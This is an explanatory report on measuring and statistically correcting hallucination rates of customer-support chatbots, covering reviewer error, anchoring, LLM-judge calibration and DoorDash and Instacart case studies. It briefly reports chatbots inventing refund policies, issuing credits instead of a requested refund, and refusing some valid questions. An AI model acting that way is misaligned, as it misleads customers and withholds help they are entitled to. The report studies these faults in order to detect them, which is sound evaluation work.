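Reviewers also rely on memory when they should open a source. Among the first reviewers in *Beyond Majority Vote*, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. The groups read different selections of answers, so these figures can't be used to rank their ability, but only the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer. Opening sources takes time (about five minutes per claim in HalluHard's check), and reviewers with many claims to check will be tempted to skip it.

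People who are busy with another task miss even more errors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, and each was missed by at least 13 physicians. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only one of the 20 sent no faulty replies. The physicians' job was to answer patients rather than look for errors, so their results are a poor guide to how trained annotators would perform, but a better guide to what would happen if the shop's support staff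 approved the chatbot's drafts between phone calls.

Confident wording misleads reviewers too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, had crowd workers mark the errors, and carefully labelled a sample themselves for comparison. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowd workers found more. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

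A reviewer's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge a single point. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can still be true. Reviewers can also overlook errors when they rate an answer as a whole. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, most of the longer medical answers that reviewers had rated fully accurate overall contained at least one section with an error. A shop should therefore ask its reviewers about each claim rather than the whole reply.

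Fatigue probably adds to these mistakes, but none of these experiments measured it. *Beyond Majority Vote* limited its adjudicators to four short tasks per batch to reduce fatigue, and its researchers say they can't distinguish mistakes caused by tiredness from real disagreement.

Experts have a smaller advantage in these comparisons than their titles suggest. Hosking and colleagues produced better labels than the crowd did, but they also took more care, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. For questions about refunds, the shop's best reviewer is probably the employee who maintains the refund policy, provided she has it open in front of her.

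### Reading the machine's verdict first

Asking reviewers to correct the judge's verdict may sway them towards it without saving time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Without help, a majority of five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Annotators took the suggestions just as readily when told they came from an AI. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

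Using the assisted labels as the truth raised GPT-4's measured F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. Agreement among the annotators can also rise because they all read the same suggestion, so high agreement doesn't rule out this influence. Themes are a matter of interpretation, and suggestions may influence reviewers less when they can look up the answer.

Huang and colleagues' results support that. After their specialists had labelled the claims alone, they reviewed the verdict and evidence of an automated checker. On the 143 claims with known answers, the first round went as follows:

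| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64 | 64 |
| **Specialist wrong, checker right** | 40 | 32 |
| **Specialist right, checker wrong** | 23 | 19 |
| **Both wrong** | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, higher than the checker's own 73%, and reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers. Some of the gain may come from simply looking at the claims again, which can't be ruled out because no group did so without the checker's help. The last row is concerning because no specialist found the right answer when the checker had also missed it.

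These specialists had settled on an answer before they saw the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, follows the same order to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For the shop, the independent labels show how often the judge and people disagree, and the review of those disagreements shows who was right. Keeping only the review could make the judge look more accurate than it is, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, while keeping only the labels could lead the shop to mistake errors the judge correctly caught for false alarms.

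### Mistakes and differences of definition

When two reviewers disagree, one may have missed an error, or they may define hallucination differently. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. In one set, they marked 176 and 154 passages, but the overlap had an F1 of at most 0.34. The low score could reflect either cause, or differences in how much text the groups marked for the same error.

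*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for sentences that can be checked only with outside knowledge, a common cause of disagreement among reviewers. In the paper's example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus has worn the green jacket, and a summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament. The summary is right, but only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can see that the article supports it. About 9% of the sentences in the paper's collection of summaries needed outside knowledge, while GPT-5 produced plain hallucinations in about 6% of its sentences. A chatbot with both percentages would have a hallucination rate of 6% or 15%, depending on whether its reviewers counted sentences that need outside knowledge as hallucinations, which they may never have discussed.

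Ding and colleagues use another label for sentences with two readings. In one summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

The shop's reviewers would face similar cases. If the payments page promises refunds within ten working days and the chatbot says "about two weeks", one reviewer may accept this as a reasonable inference while another flags it because the number isn't on the page. If the chatbot tells a customer on day 31 that she can "probably" return her kettle, one reviewer may see a false statement and another a cautious one. More careful reading won't settle either case. To find out why two reviewers disagree, the shop can show them both the same passage of the policy. If one then changes his verdict, he had missed something. If they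 agree on what the policy means but still disagree about the chatbot's answer, the shop needs a clearer definition of a hallucination.

Reviewers agree much more when they have a fixed standard. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, two reviewers compared 432 answers about heart failure with a clinical guideline and other evidence, and reached a kappa of 0.84. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reports 0.91 for hallucinations in 1,876 diagnostic answers, and its raters had to discuss only 81 disputed cases. The first reviewers in *Beyond Majority Vote* chose their own sources, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a similar scale. These figures don't measure how many hallucinations both reviewers missed.

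### A review procedure

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) controlled many of these sources of error when they labelled 1,913 claims from Japanese chatbot answers. Three annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using the same preselected web pages, and recorded the passage behind each verdict. If one annotator found a passage that settled the claim, the final label followed that passage, even if the other two found no evidence. This rule makes sense because failing to find evidence doesn't show that none exists.

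Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage that the original annotators had used, so this tested whether people read the passage the same way, not whether the original annotators had found the right one.

The shop could build its own procedure from these studies in five steps:

1. Write the definitions before anyone labels a claim. They should state which document takes precedence, which date applies, and how to treat hedges, inferences and true statements that the documents don't contain. This prevents disputes about meaning from looking like mistakes. Ding and colleagues also made annotators pass a quiz on difficult cases. After similar training, pairs of annotators in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.79 in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi.

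2. Give every reviewer the same policy pages and tool records, with enough time to read them, and require a quotation for each verdict. This prevents reviewers from relying on memory or being won over by confident wording. *LongNovel* (2026), which checked summaries of novels, set no strict time limits, and agreement ranged from 0.82 to 1.0 depending on the type of error.

3. Have two people label each claim separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or which version of the chatbot wrote the reply. This prevents anchoring, and the second reader catches some of what the first one missed.

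4. Send disagreements to a third person, who sees both arguments but not which came from the judge. Include some claims that everyone passed, since shared mistakes cause no disagreement. This step prevents a persuasive machine, or a persuasive colleague, from settling the matter.

5. Hide some claims with known answers among the others, as Huang and colleagues did. This prevents the shop from mistaking agreement for accuracy.

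The separate labels from the third step also give a rough estimate of how many hallucinations both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 hallucinations and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 30. If she found half of all the hallucinations, the total is 50. Together they found 40, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but both tend to find the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones, so the real number of missed hallucinations is probably higher.

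Planting known hallucinations measures a reviewer's recall more directly. If she catches 28 of 40, her recall is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The shop could also plant half of them early in her shift and half late to check whether she misses more when she is tired, though it would need more than 40 to detect a small difference.

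## How can a measured hallucination rate be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

A judge can agree with people on nine answers in ten and still report five times the true hallucination rate. In the TruthfulQA check, GPT-5 mini had a recall of 99.5% and a specificity of 91.5%. Suppose it grades 10,000 answers from the shop's chatbot, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. It flags 199 of the wrong answers, but also 833 (8.5%) of the 9,800 correct ones. The measured hallucination rate is therefore 10.3%, although only about one in five of the 1,032 flags is right.

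The error is this large only because hallucinations are rare. If half the answers were wrong, the rate measured with the same judge would be 54%, close to the true 50%.

### Working back from the flags

Every flag is either a hallucination that the judge caught or a correct answer that it wrongly flagged, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

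true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the shop's figures, the corrected rate is (0.1032 + 0.915 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.915 − 1) = 0.0182 / 0.91, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

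The first equation can also set a pass mark, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If the shop will release its chatbot only when fewer than 3% of answers are wrong, the flagged rate has to be reliably below 0.085 + 0.91 × 0.03, or about 11.2%.

The corrected rate came out at exactly 2% because the example treated recall and specificity as known. In practice the shop estimates them from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Let *π* be the true rate, *p* the flagged rate among *n* judged answers, *R* recall and *S* specificity. If the calibration set has *m*<sub>1</sub> hallucinations and *m*<sub>0</sub> correct answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

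[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² S(1 − S)/m<sub>0</sub> + π² R(1 − R)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (R + S − 1)²

The TruthfulQA check had 873 incorrect answers and 980 correct ones, which gives a margin of error of 2.0 percentage points at the 95% level, so the shop's true rate could be from about 0% to 4%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from specificity. Judging a million more answers would only reduce the margin to 1.9 points. Lowering recall to 90% would only change the corrected rate from 2.0% to 2.2%.

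Confidence intervals that leave out this uncertainty are too narrow and can miss the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. For all but a few values of the true rate, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The formula can give a negative rate. If the shop had measured specificity as 89%, it would expect the judge to flag 11% of correct answers, which is more than the 10.3% of all answers that the judge did flag. The corrected rate would be −0.8%. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether the items language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper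 kept the raw rates as its main result.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. A team that does the same should still report the upper end, because a chatbot may hallucinate even when its estimated rate is negative. The estimate may be negative because the calibration set was too small, or because the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new answers than on the calibration set.

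### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating the judge's recall and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions, without assuming anything about the machine's accuracy. The shop averages the judge's verdicts over all its conversations, then adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on a randomly chosen calibration set.

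Suppose the judge alone labels 10,000 simulated conversations and flags 1,032 of them, or 10.32%. The shop picks another 500 at random from the same batch, and both people and the judge label them. People find a hallucination in 10. The judge flags those 10 and 42 others, for a total of 52. The human rate minus the judge's rate on these 500 is (10 − 52) / 500, or −8.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10.32% − 8.4% = 1.92%.

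The variance has two parts, one for each set of conversations:

0.1032 × 0.8968 / 10,000 + 0.0769 / 500 = 0.000163

Here 0.0769 is the variance of the differences between human and machine labels. The square root of the total is 0.0128. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 4.4%.

The shop would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. People found 10 hallucinations in 500 conversations, which is a rate of 2% with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The plain method is less precise because its correction depends on how often the judge and people disagree, and they disagreed 42 times, far more than the 10 hallucinations people found.

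A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 500)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. A formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, gives a best λ of about 0.18 here. With that value, the estimate becomes 1.99% with a margin of 1.1 points. The 10,000 automated verdicts add about as much precision as 100 more human labels would.

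The judge helps much more when hallucinations are common. The table gives the expected margins of error, in percentage points, for the same judge and the same numbers of conversations.

| Method | 2% of conversations contain a hallucination | 20% of conversations contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels only** | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
| **Rogan and Gladen's formula** | ±2.7 | ±2.6 |
| **Plain prediction-powered inference** | ±2.5 | ±2.4 |
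| **PPI++** | ±1.1 | ±2.1 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. For yes-or-no verdicts, they also show that no method based on the same data and assumptions does better than PPI++ with the best weight. All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so the corrected rate doesn't include hallucinations that both the reviewers and the judge miss.

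### How many human labels?

If the shop has far more judged conversations than labelled ones, the number of labels it needs for PPI++ is roughly

3.84 × π(1 − π)(1 − r²) / margin²

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With this judge, *r*² is about 0.18 when 2% of conversations contain a hallucination and 0.68 when 20% do. A margin of one point at 2% takes about 620 labels, compared with 750 if people work alone. A margin of two points at 20% takes about 500 instead of 1,540. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for this kind of planning.

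Rogan and Gladen's formula requires a more accurate judge before it saves any human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that a judge with 95% recall and 95% specificity gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if more than about 6% of answers are wrong. A judge with both figures below 85% never does. They also tested judges on preferences rather than hallucinations. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

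### Counting conversations, not turns

If the shop labels 500 replies from 100 conversations, it has fewer than 500 independent observations, because a chatbot that invents a free courier in its third reply is likely to mention it again in its fourth. The formula for independent votes on a panel of judges applies here too. If each conversation has five replies and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 replies provide about as much information as 227 independent ones.

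In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) used 202 conversations with chatbots to test whether measurements of a turn were related to labels such as manipulation. Treating turns as independent produced 65 statistically significant relationships, but 46% of them failed once he allowed for turns belonging to the same conversation. The size of the problem varies a lot between datasets. One of the four users supplied 79% of his data, and the share that failed on three public collections of dialogue was between 0% and 5%.

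Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) used a face recognition system to find politicians in television news, where neighbouring images resemble each other. The standard intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time but contained it less than 60%. Their corrected method, which treats each group of related images as a unit, could reach 95%. It also works when people have labelled only some of the items in a group, so the shop could label one or two replies in each of many conversations instead of every reply in a few.

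Simulated conversations can also be related because they share a scenario. If the shop runs 200 scenarios 50 times each, it has 10,000 conversations but only 200 situations. To estimate how the chatbot would do in other situations, the shop should treat each scenario, rather than each conversation, as one unit of analysis.

One way to do this is a *cluster bootstrap*, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines with Rogan and Gladen's formula. That study used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for recall and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates, and applied the formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of results as the interval. The shop could resample whole scenarios in the same way.

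### Sampling when hallucinations are rare

A random sample of 500 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no hallucination at all if the true rate is 0.2%.

The shop can use the judge to decide where people should look. Suppose it has 1,032 flagged conversations and 8,968 passed ones, and people label 250 chosen at random from each group. They find hallucinations in 48 of the flagged conversations and in none of the passed ones. The shop then weights each group by its share of all conversations:

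0.1032 × 48/250 + 0.8968 × 0/250 = 2.0%

Dividing 48 by 500 would give 9.6%, an overestimate because the sample contains far too many flagged conversations. The flagged group adds a margin of error of only 0.5 points, but finding no hallucinations in 250 passed conversations still leaves room for a rate of about 1.2% among them. That could add another 1.1 points to the total, so the shop would benefit from using more of its labels on passed conversations.

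The shop should choose its sampling plan before labelling starts and keep to it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results. If the shop keeps labelling more of whichever topic looks worst, the usual confidence intervals may be wrong.

Random sampling becomes impractical for extremely rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates that were mostly close to direct counts for rates as low as a few failures in 100,000, while direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. But some of its weighted estimates were far off when the sampling rarely found failures, because a single failure could determine the result.

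### Can the judge replace an annotator?

A correction always needs some human labels. Separate tests check whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each human annotator in turn, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the evidence rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. The researchers tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model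 used its best prompt.

The raw rate may be unreliable even if the judge passes the test, because the test measures only agreement, and a random sample of 100 conversations may contain just two hallucinations.

### Comparing two versions of the chatbot

If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, the false alarms partly cancel and the measured difference is

(recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

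The factor in brackets is called *Youden's J*. If recall is 80% and specificity is 90%, *J* is 0.7, and a true improvement of 5 percentage points is measured as 3.5 points. The better version still gets the lower measured rate on average, but the shop needs more conversations to be sure which version is better.

If the judge's error rates differ between two chatbot versions, the worse version can appear better. Suppose version A hallucinates in 4% of answers and version B in 3%. The judge has 90% recall on both, but its specificity is 95% on A and only 92% on B, perhaps because B hedges more. It flags 8.4% of A's answers and 10.5% of B's, so B looks worse. If the shop then corrects both rates using the judge's error rates on A, it gets 4.0% for A and 6.4% for B, which widens the gap from 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points in the wrong direction.

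Fiedler (2026) found this in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compares the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge. A negative number means Qwen was ahead.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | +0.3 | +4.8 |
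| **Raw verdicts** | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| **Rogan and Gladen, one calibration set for both models** | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| **Rogan and Gladen, a calibration set for each model** | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| **PPI++, a calibration set for each model** | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Qwen 33 points ahead when Gemma was actually better, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Using a separate calibration set for each model avoided the false certainty, but the interval from Rogan and Gladen's formula then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the two values of *J* did not differ significantly.

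The same doubt applies to Anaokar and colleagues' ranking of five legal chatbots, because people had labelled conversations from only one design. A shop comparing two versions should label conversations from both, run both on the same scenarios, and pair their results by scenario when calculating the interval. Fiedler also recommends reporting *J* for each version and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between versions.

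### From simulated conversations to real ones

Before release, the shop can label only simulated conversations. If it later applies the same correction to conversations with real customers, it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same.

The two methods rely on different forms of this assumption. Rogan and Gladen's formula still works when the hallucination rate changes, as long as recall and specificity don't. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human and machine labels stays the same, but that difference usually changes with the hallucination rate. Suppose 20% of simulated conversations contain a hallucination but only 2% of real ones do. With the judge from the earlier example and a correction based on the simulated conversations, prediction-powered inference would give 3.6% for the real ones, while Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give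 the correct 2%.

The formula makes a strong assumption that the judge's recall and specificity are the same on real conversations as on simulated ones. Real customers write shorter messages and leave more unsaid, so the judge may be less able to identify what a reply refers to. If specificity is 91.5% on simulated conversations but 88% on real ones, the formula will turn a true hallucination rate of 2% into 5.8%. If specificity is 95% on real conversations, the formula will turn the same true rate into −1.8%. Fiedler warns that his checks on *J* would not detect a mismatch between the calibration set and the answers under test.

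No published study seems to have compared a judge's errors on simulated and real conversations with the same chatbot. The closest evidence concerns other changes of setting. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple correction worked well for retail conversations, but recommends setting corrections separately for each subject and each measure. Burdisso and colleagues checked their judge against people on five of the 24 tasks in DialFork and then applied it to all 24, but used the results only as an additional check on the dataset.

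*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) fitted a correction on one collection of conversations and applied it to another. The gaps between judges' scores became three to ten times smaller. But the judges were still poor at picking the more successful of two conversations, and most did no better than a rule that always chose the shorter one. Agreement among corrected judges is therefore weak evidence that the correction works on the new conversations.

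The shop can check its judge by having people label a random sample of real conversations soon after release. With 500 correct simulated conversations and 500 correct real ones, the difference in the judge's specificity has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is barely small enough to detect the changes in the example above. Until the shop has done this check, the corrected rate applies only to customers like the simulated ones.

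## What is gained and lost by testing automatically instead of reading transcripts afterwards?

The food-delivery company DoorDash used to test each change to its support chatbot by releasing it to a small share of customers, often 1%, and having engineers read the transcripts to decide whether it was safe. Gong and Bamba (2026) write in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* that this worked while launches were infrequent and the chatbot did less. As the company expanded the chatbot, each review cycle grew to weeks or months. DoorDash now tests changes on simulated customers first. Its posts are the most detailed public account of such a switch, but the company is reporting on its own product.

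### DoorDash's simulated customers

In DoorDash's system, a language model turns each past support transcript into a scenario, stand-in services answer the chatbot's lookups, and automated judges pass or fail the finished conversation on each criterion separately.

In a test of questions about order status, the simulator held 302 conversations in five minutes, and 46% of them escalated to human staff. DoorDash collected 175 conversations from 1% of live traffic in seven hours, and 44% escalated. Gong and Bamba take the similar rates as a sign that the simulated conversations were representative. With so few conversations, though, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Escalation rates also don't measure whether the chatbot's answers are true, since it can invent a policy in a conversation that never reaches a human.

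The result on hallucinations comes from an earlier post, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot in that post received so many raw records about each order that it misread fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The engineers built scenarios from the failed conversations and wrote a yes-or-no hallucination check for a judge. They then tried dozens of ways to condense the records before the chatbot wrote its reply. Hallucinations in simulation fell by 90%, and according to the post, "this result carried over into production".

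To check its automated judges, DoorDash had staff label a sample of conversations, calculate the judge's precision, recall and F1 against those labels, and revise the prompt until precision and recall passed a threshold. The posts don't give the threshold, the scores, the hallucination rate before the change, the number of conversations behind the 90% reduction, or the rate in live traffic. The starting rate matters because a fall from 20% to 2% spares far more customers than a fall from 1% to 0.1%, though both are 90% reductions.

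If DoorDash counted flags without correcting them, the 90% fall limits how high the judge's false-alarm rate could have been. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of sound conversations would still flag about 10% if the chatbot never hallucinated, so the flagged rate could fall by 90% only if the judge had flagged every conversation at the start. The judge's false-alarm rate on these scenarios was therefore at most about 10%, and probably much lower. The 90% figure can't be used to estimate recall, because a judge that missed half the hallucinations both before and after the change would report the same fall.

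Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The engineers chose the best of many designs using scenarios built from known failures, and the posts don't mention a separate set of scenarios for checking the final design. After release, DoorDash monitored live conversations with the same judges it had used in simulation. That is reasonable evidence that the kinds of hallucination the judges can detect became rarer with real customers, but the judges would probably miss the same kinds in live conversations as they do in simulation.

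### What happens before a customer sees the fault

One of Gong and Bamba's sample conversations shows the benefit of testing early. A simulated customer whose order never arrived asked for $18 back on her card. The chatbot gave her $18 in DoorDash credits instead, admitted the mistake when she objected, and said it couldn't reverse it. The payment went to a stand-in service, so no real customer was affected. An engineer reading transcripts afterwards would have found the mistake after a real customer had been denied the refund she chose.

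Early testing also helps when fixing one fault causes another. Anthropic warns that teams without such tests get stuck catching problems only in production. Reading transcripts can reveal the new fault only after some customers have encountered it, whereas teams can rerun every earlier simulated test on the repaired version within minutes.

DoorDash used its tests this way when it changed the language model behind Ask DoorDash, its assistant for ordering food and groceries. Xu, Flores and Jain (2026), in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, report that scores dropped sharply when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new model formatted some tool inputs differently, and it needed explicit instructions for things the old model had done unprompted, such as not embellishing what the tools returned. Once the engineers fixed these problems, scores returned to their previous level. DoorDash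 then released the new model, which cut waiting times by 35%, and saw no loss of quality in live traffic.

### Time and money

In the order-status test, simulated conversations arrived about 145 times as fast as live ones. Part of that gap arose because DoorDash cautiously released the change to only 1% of customers. Releasing it to 10% would have produced 175 conversations in about 42 minutes, but it would also have exposed ten times as many people per hour to any fault.

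A full test of Ask DoorDash runs 50 scenarios eight times each. An engineer typing the customer's side would need about a minute per conversation, or more than six hours for all 400. The simulator takes about 20 minutes. Neither figure includes judging the conversations, so the time saved is greater if people would otherwise have to do that too. Warne and colleagues report that the time between changing a prompt for the support chatbot and seeing the effect fell from days to hours.

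The posts don't give the cost of building or running these tests. For a small shop, whether automated testing saves time depends mostly on how often it changes its chatbot. Suppose an engineer needs 240 hours to write the scenarios, build the stand-ins and check the judge. Reading 300 transcripts at three minutes each takes 15 hours per release, while reading only the failures from an automated test takes 3 hours. The automated test saves 12 hours per release, so it makes up for the setup time after 20 releases. That would take about five months for a shop that releases a change every week and five years for one that releases every quarter.

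This estimate leaves out maintenance. When the shop changes its refund policy, someone has to update the scenarios, the expected answers and perhaps the judge's instructions. The customer-service system in *CARE*, built at the food-delivery service Keeta, reduces this work by generating a new set of test cases whenever the company's procedures change. Reading transcripts doesn't require this preparation, though the readers still need the current policy.

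### Rare faults and unexpected ones

Reading a sample of transcripts finds common faults and misses rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of conversations and people read *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the shop's chatbot has held 100,000 conversations and the staff read 1,000. A fault that occurs in 1 conversation in 500 has affected about 200 customers, and the staff have an 86% chance of reading at least one of those conversations. A fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 has affected about ten customers, and the chance of reading one of their conversations is under 10%. To raise it to 95%, the staff would have to read about 26,000 conversations. Even then, they might miss the mistake in a faulty reply they read, as human reviewers often do.

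A judge or a simulated customer can greatly improve these odds or reduce them to zero. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations and that a suitable scenario exposes the fault in 30% of runs.

| Method | Chance of meeting a 1-in-500 fault | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| **People read 1,000 real conversations at random** | 86% | under 10% |
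| **People read 1,000 that the judge flagged; it flags 80% of cases of this fault** | over 99% | 82% |
| **People read 1,000 that the judge flagged; it never flags this fault** | 0% | 0% |
| **Ten simulated runs of a suitable scenario** | 97% | 97% |
| **Simulated runs with no suitable scenario** | 0% | 0% |

Simulated users let engineers test rare situations without waiting for a real customer to raise them. An engineer can run ten conversations in an afternoon about returning half of a two-for-one offer bought with a gift card, even if only one real customer in 10,000 would ever ask about it. But someone has to think of the situation first or find it in an old transcript.

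The best argument for continuing to read transcripts comes from the DoorDash case, where people reviewing conversations from the chatbot's early launches discovered that it was inventing policies. The simulator and judge then measured whether each repair worked. Warne and colleagues write that the company still relies on manual review to find what needs improving, and that engineers mostly analyze failed simulations by reading them.

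In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues from Airbnb similarly advise reading about 100 outputs before building any automated test. In their fictionalized example of an assistant for support policies, 15 of 100 answers contained policy details that were not in the source documents. The assistant also gave some answers that were too long and refused some valid questions. Reading 100 outputs is enough to find faults like these, but a fault that occurs once in 500 outputs has only an 18% chance of appearing among them. Reading therefore gives the team a first list of faults to test for, which they need to add to after release.

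Real transcripts also show how customers actually write, including the short messages and misunderstandings that simulated users reproduce imperfectly. *CARE* reports a case where simulated and live results diverged. After the first update to Keeta's own model, its combined score in simulation rose from 93.3 to 94.4. In live traffic, its customer satisfaction had been 4.6 points below that of the model it was meant to replace, and the gap grew to 8.0 points. Few customers had left ratings in this early period, so chance may explain the change. After five updates, satisfaction was about equal for the two models. Satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy either, but the case shows why a better simulated score shouldn't be the only reason to release a chatbot to everyone.

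### Scoring real conversations automatically

A company can also have an automated judge read conversations with real customers. This is as realistic as manual review and spares people most of the reading, but the customer has already received the wrong answer by the time the judge flags it.

The grocery-delivery company Instacart built a system called LACE to evaluate its support chatbot automatically. According to the company's own account, Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, LACE samples support chats in proportion to their topics and marks each one true or false on criteria such as factual correctness, relevance and efficiency. The results go to dashboards where staff can open the failed chats and see why each one failed. In one chat, a customer asked for a representative, and the chatbot asked whether it could try to help first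 or should connect a specialist. When the customer wrote "Continue where we left off", the chatbot repeated its question word for word, and LACE flagged it for losing the context.

Instacart tried three ways of judging its chatbot with a model: a single verdict, a verdict that the model then reviews, and a debate in which one model criticizes the chatbot as a demanding customer would, a second defends it, and a third decides. Wu reports that the debate was most accurate on simple criteria such as professionalism, where it was nearly perfect, and was over 90% accurate on criteria that depend on knowledge of how Instacart works.

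A judge sometimes needs that knowledge to tell whether a reply is right. For example, a customer might write that the shopper's card was declined and mention his own digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with a company card, so a reply about the customer's wallet would be irrelevant, but a judge that didn't know this could easily pass it. Instacart repeatedly compared LACE's ratings with people's and revised the criteria until the two sets of ratings agreed well. Wu doesn't give the number of chats or separate figures for missed errors and false alarms, so readers can't tell from the 90% how many hallucinations LACE would miss.

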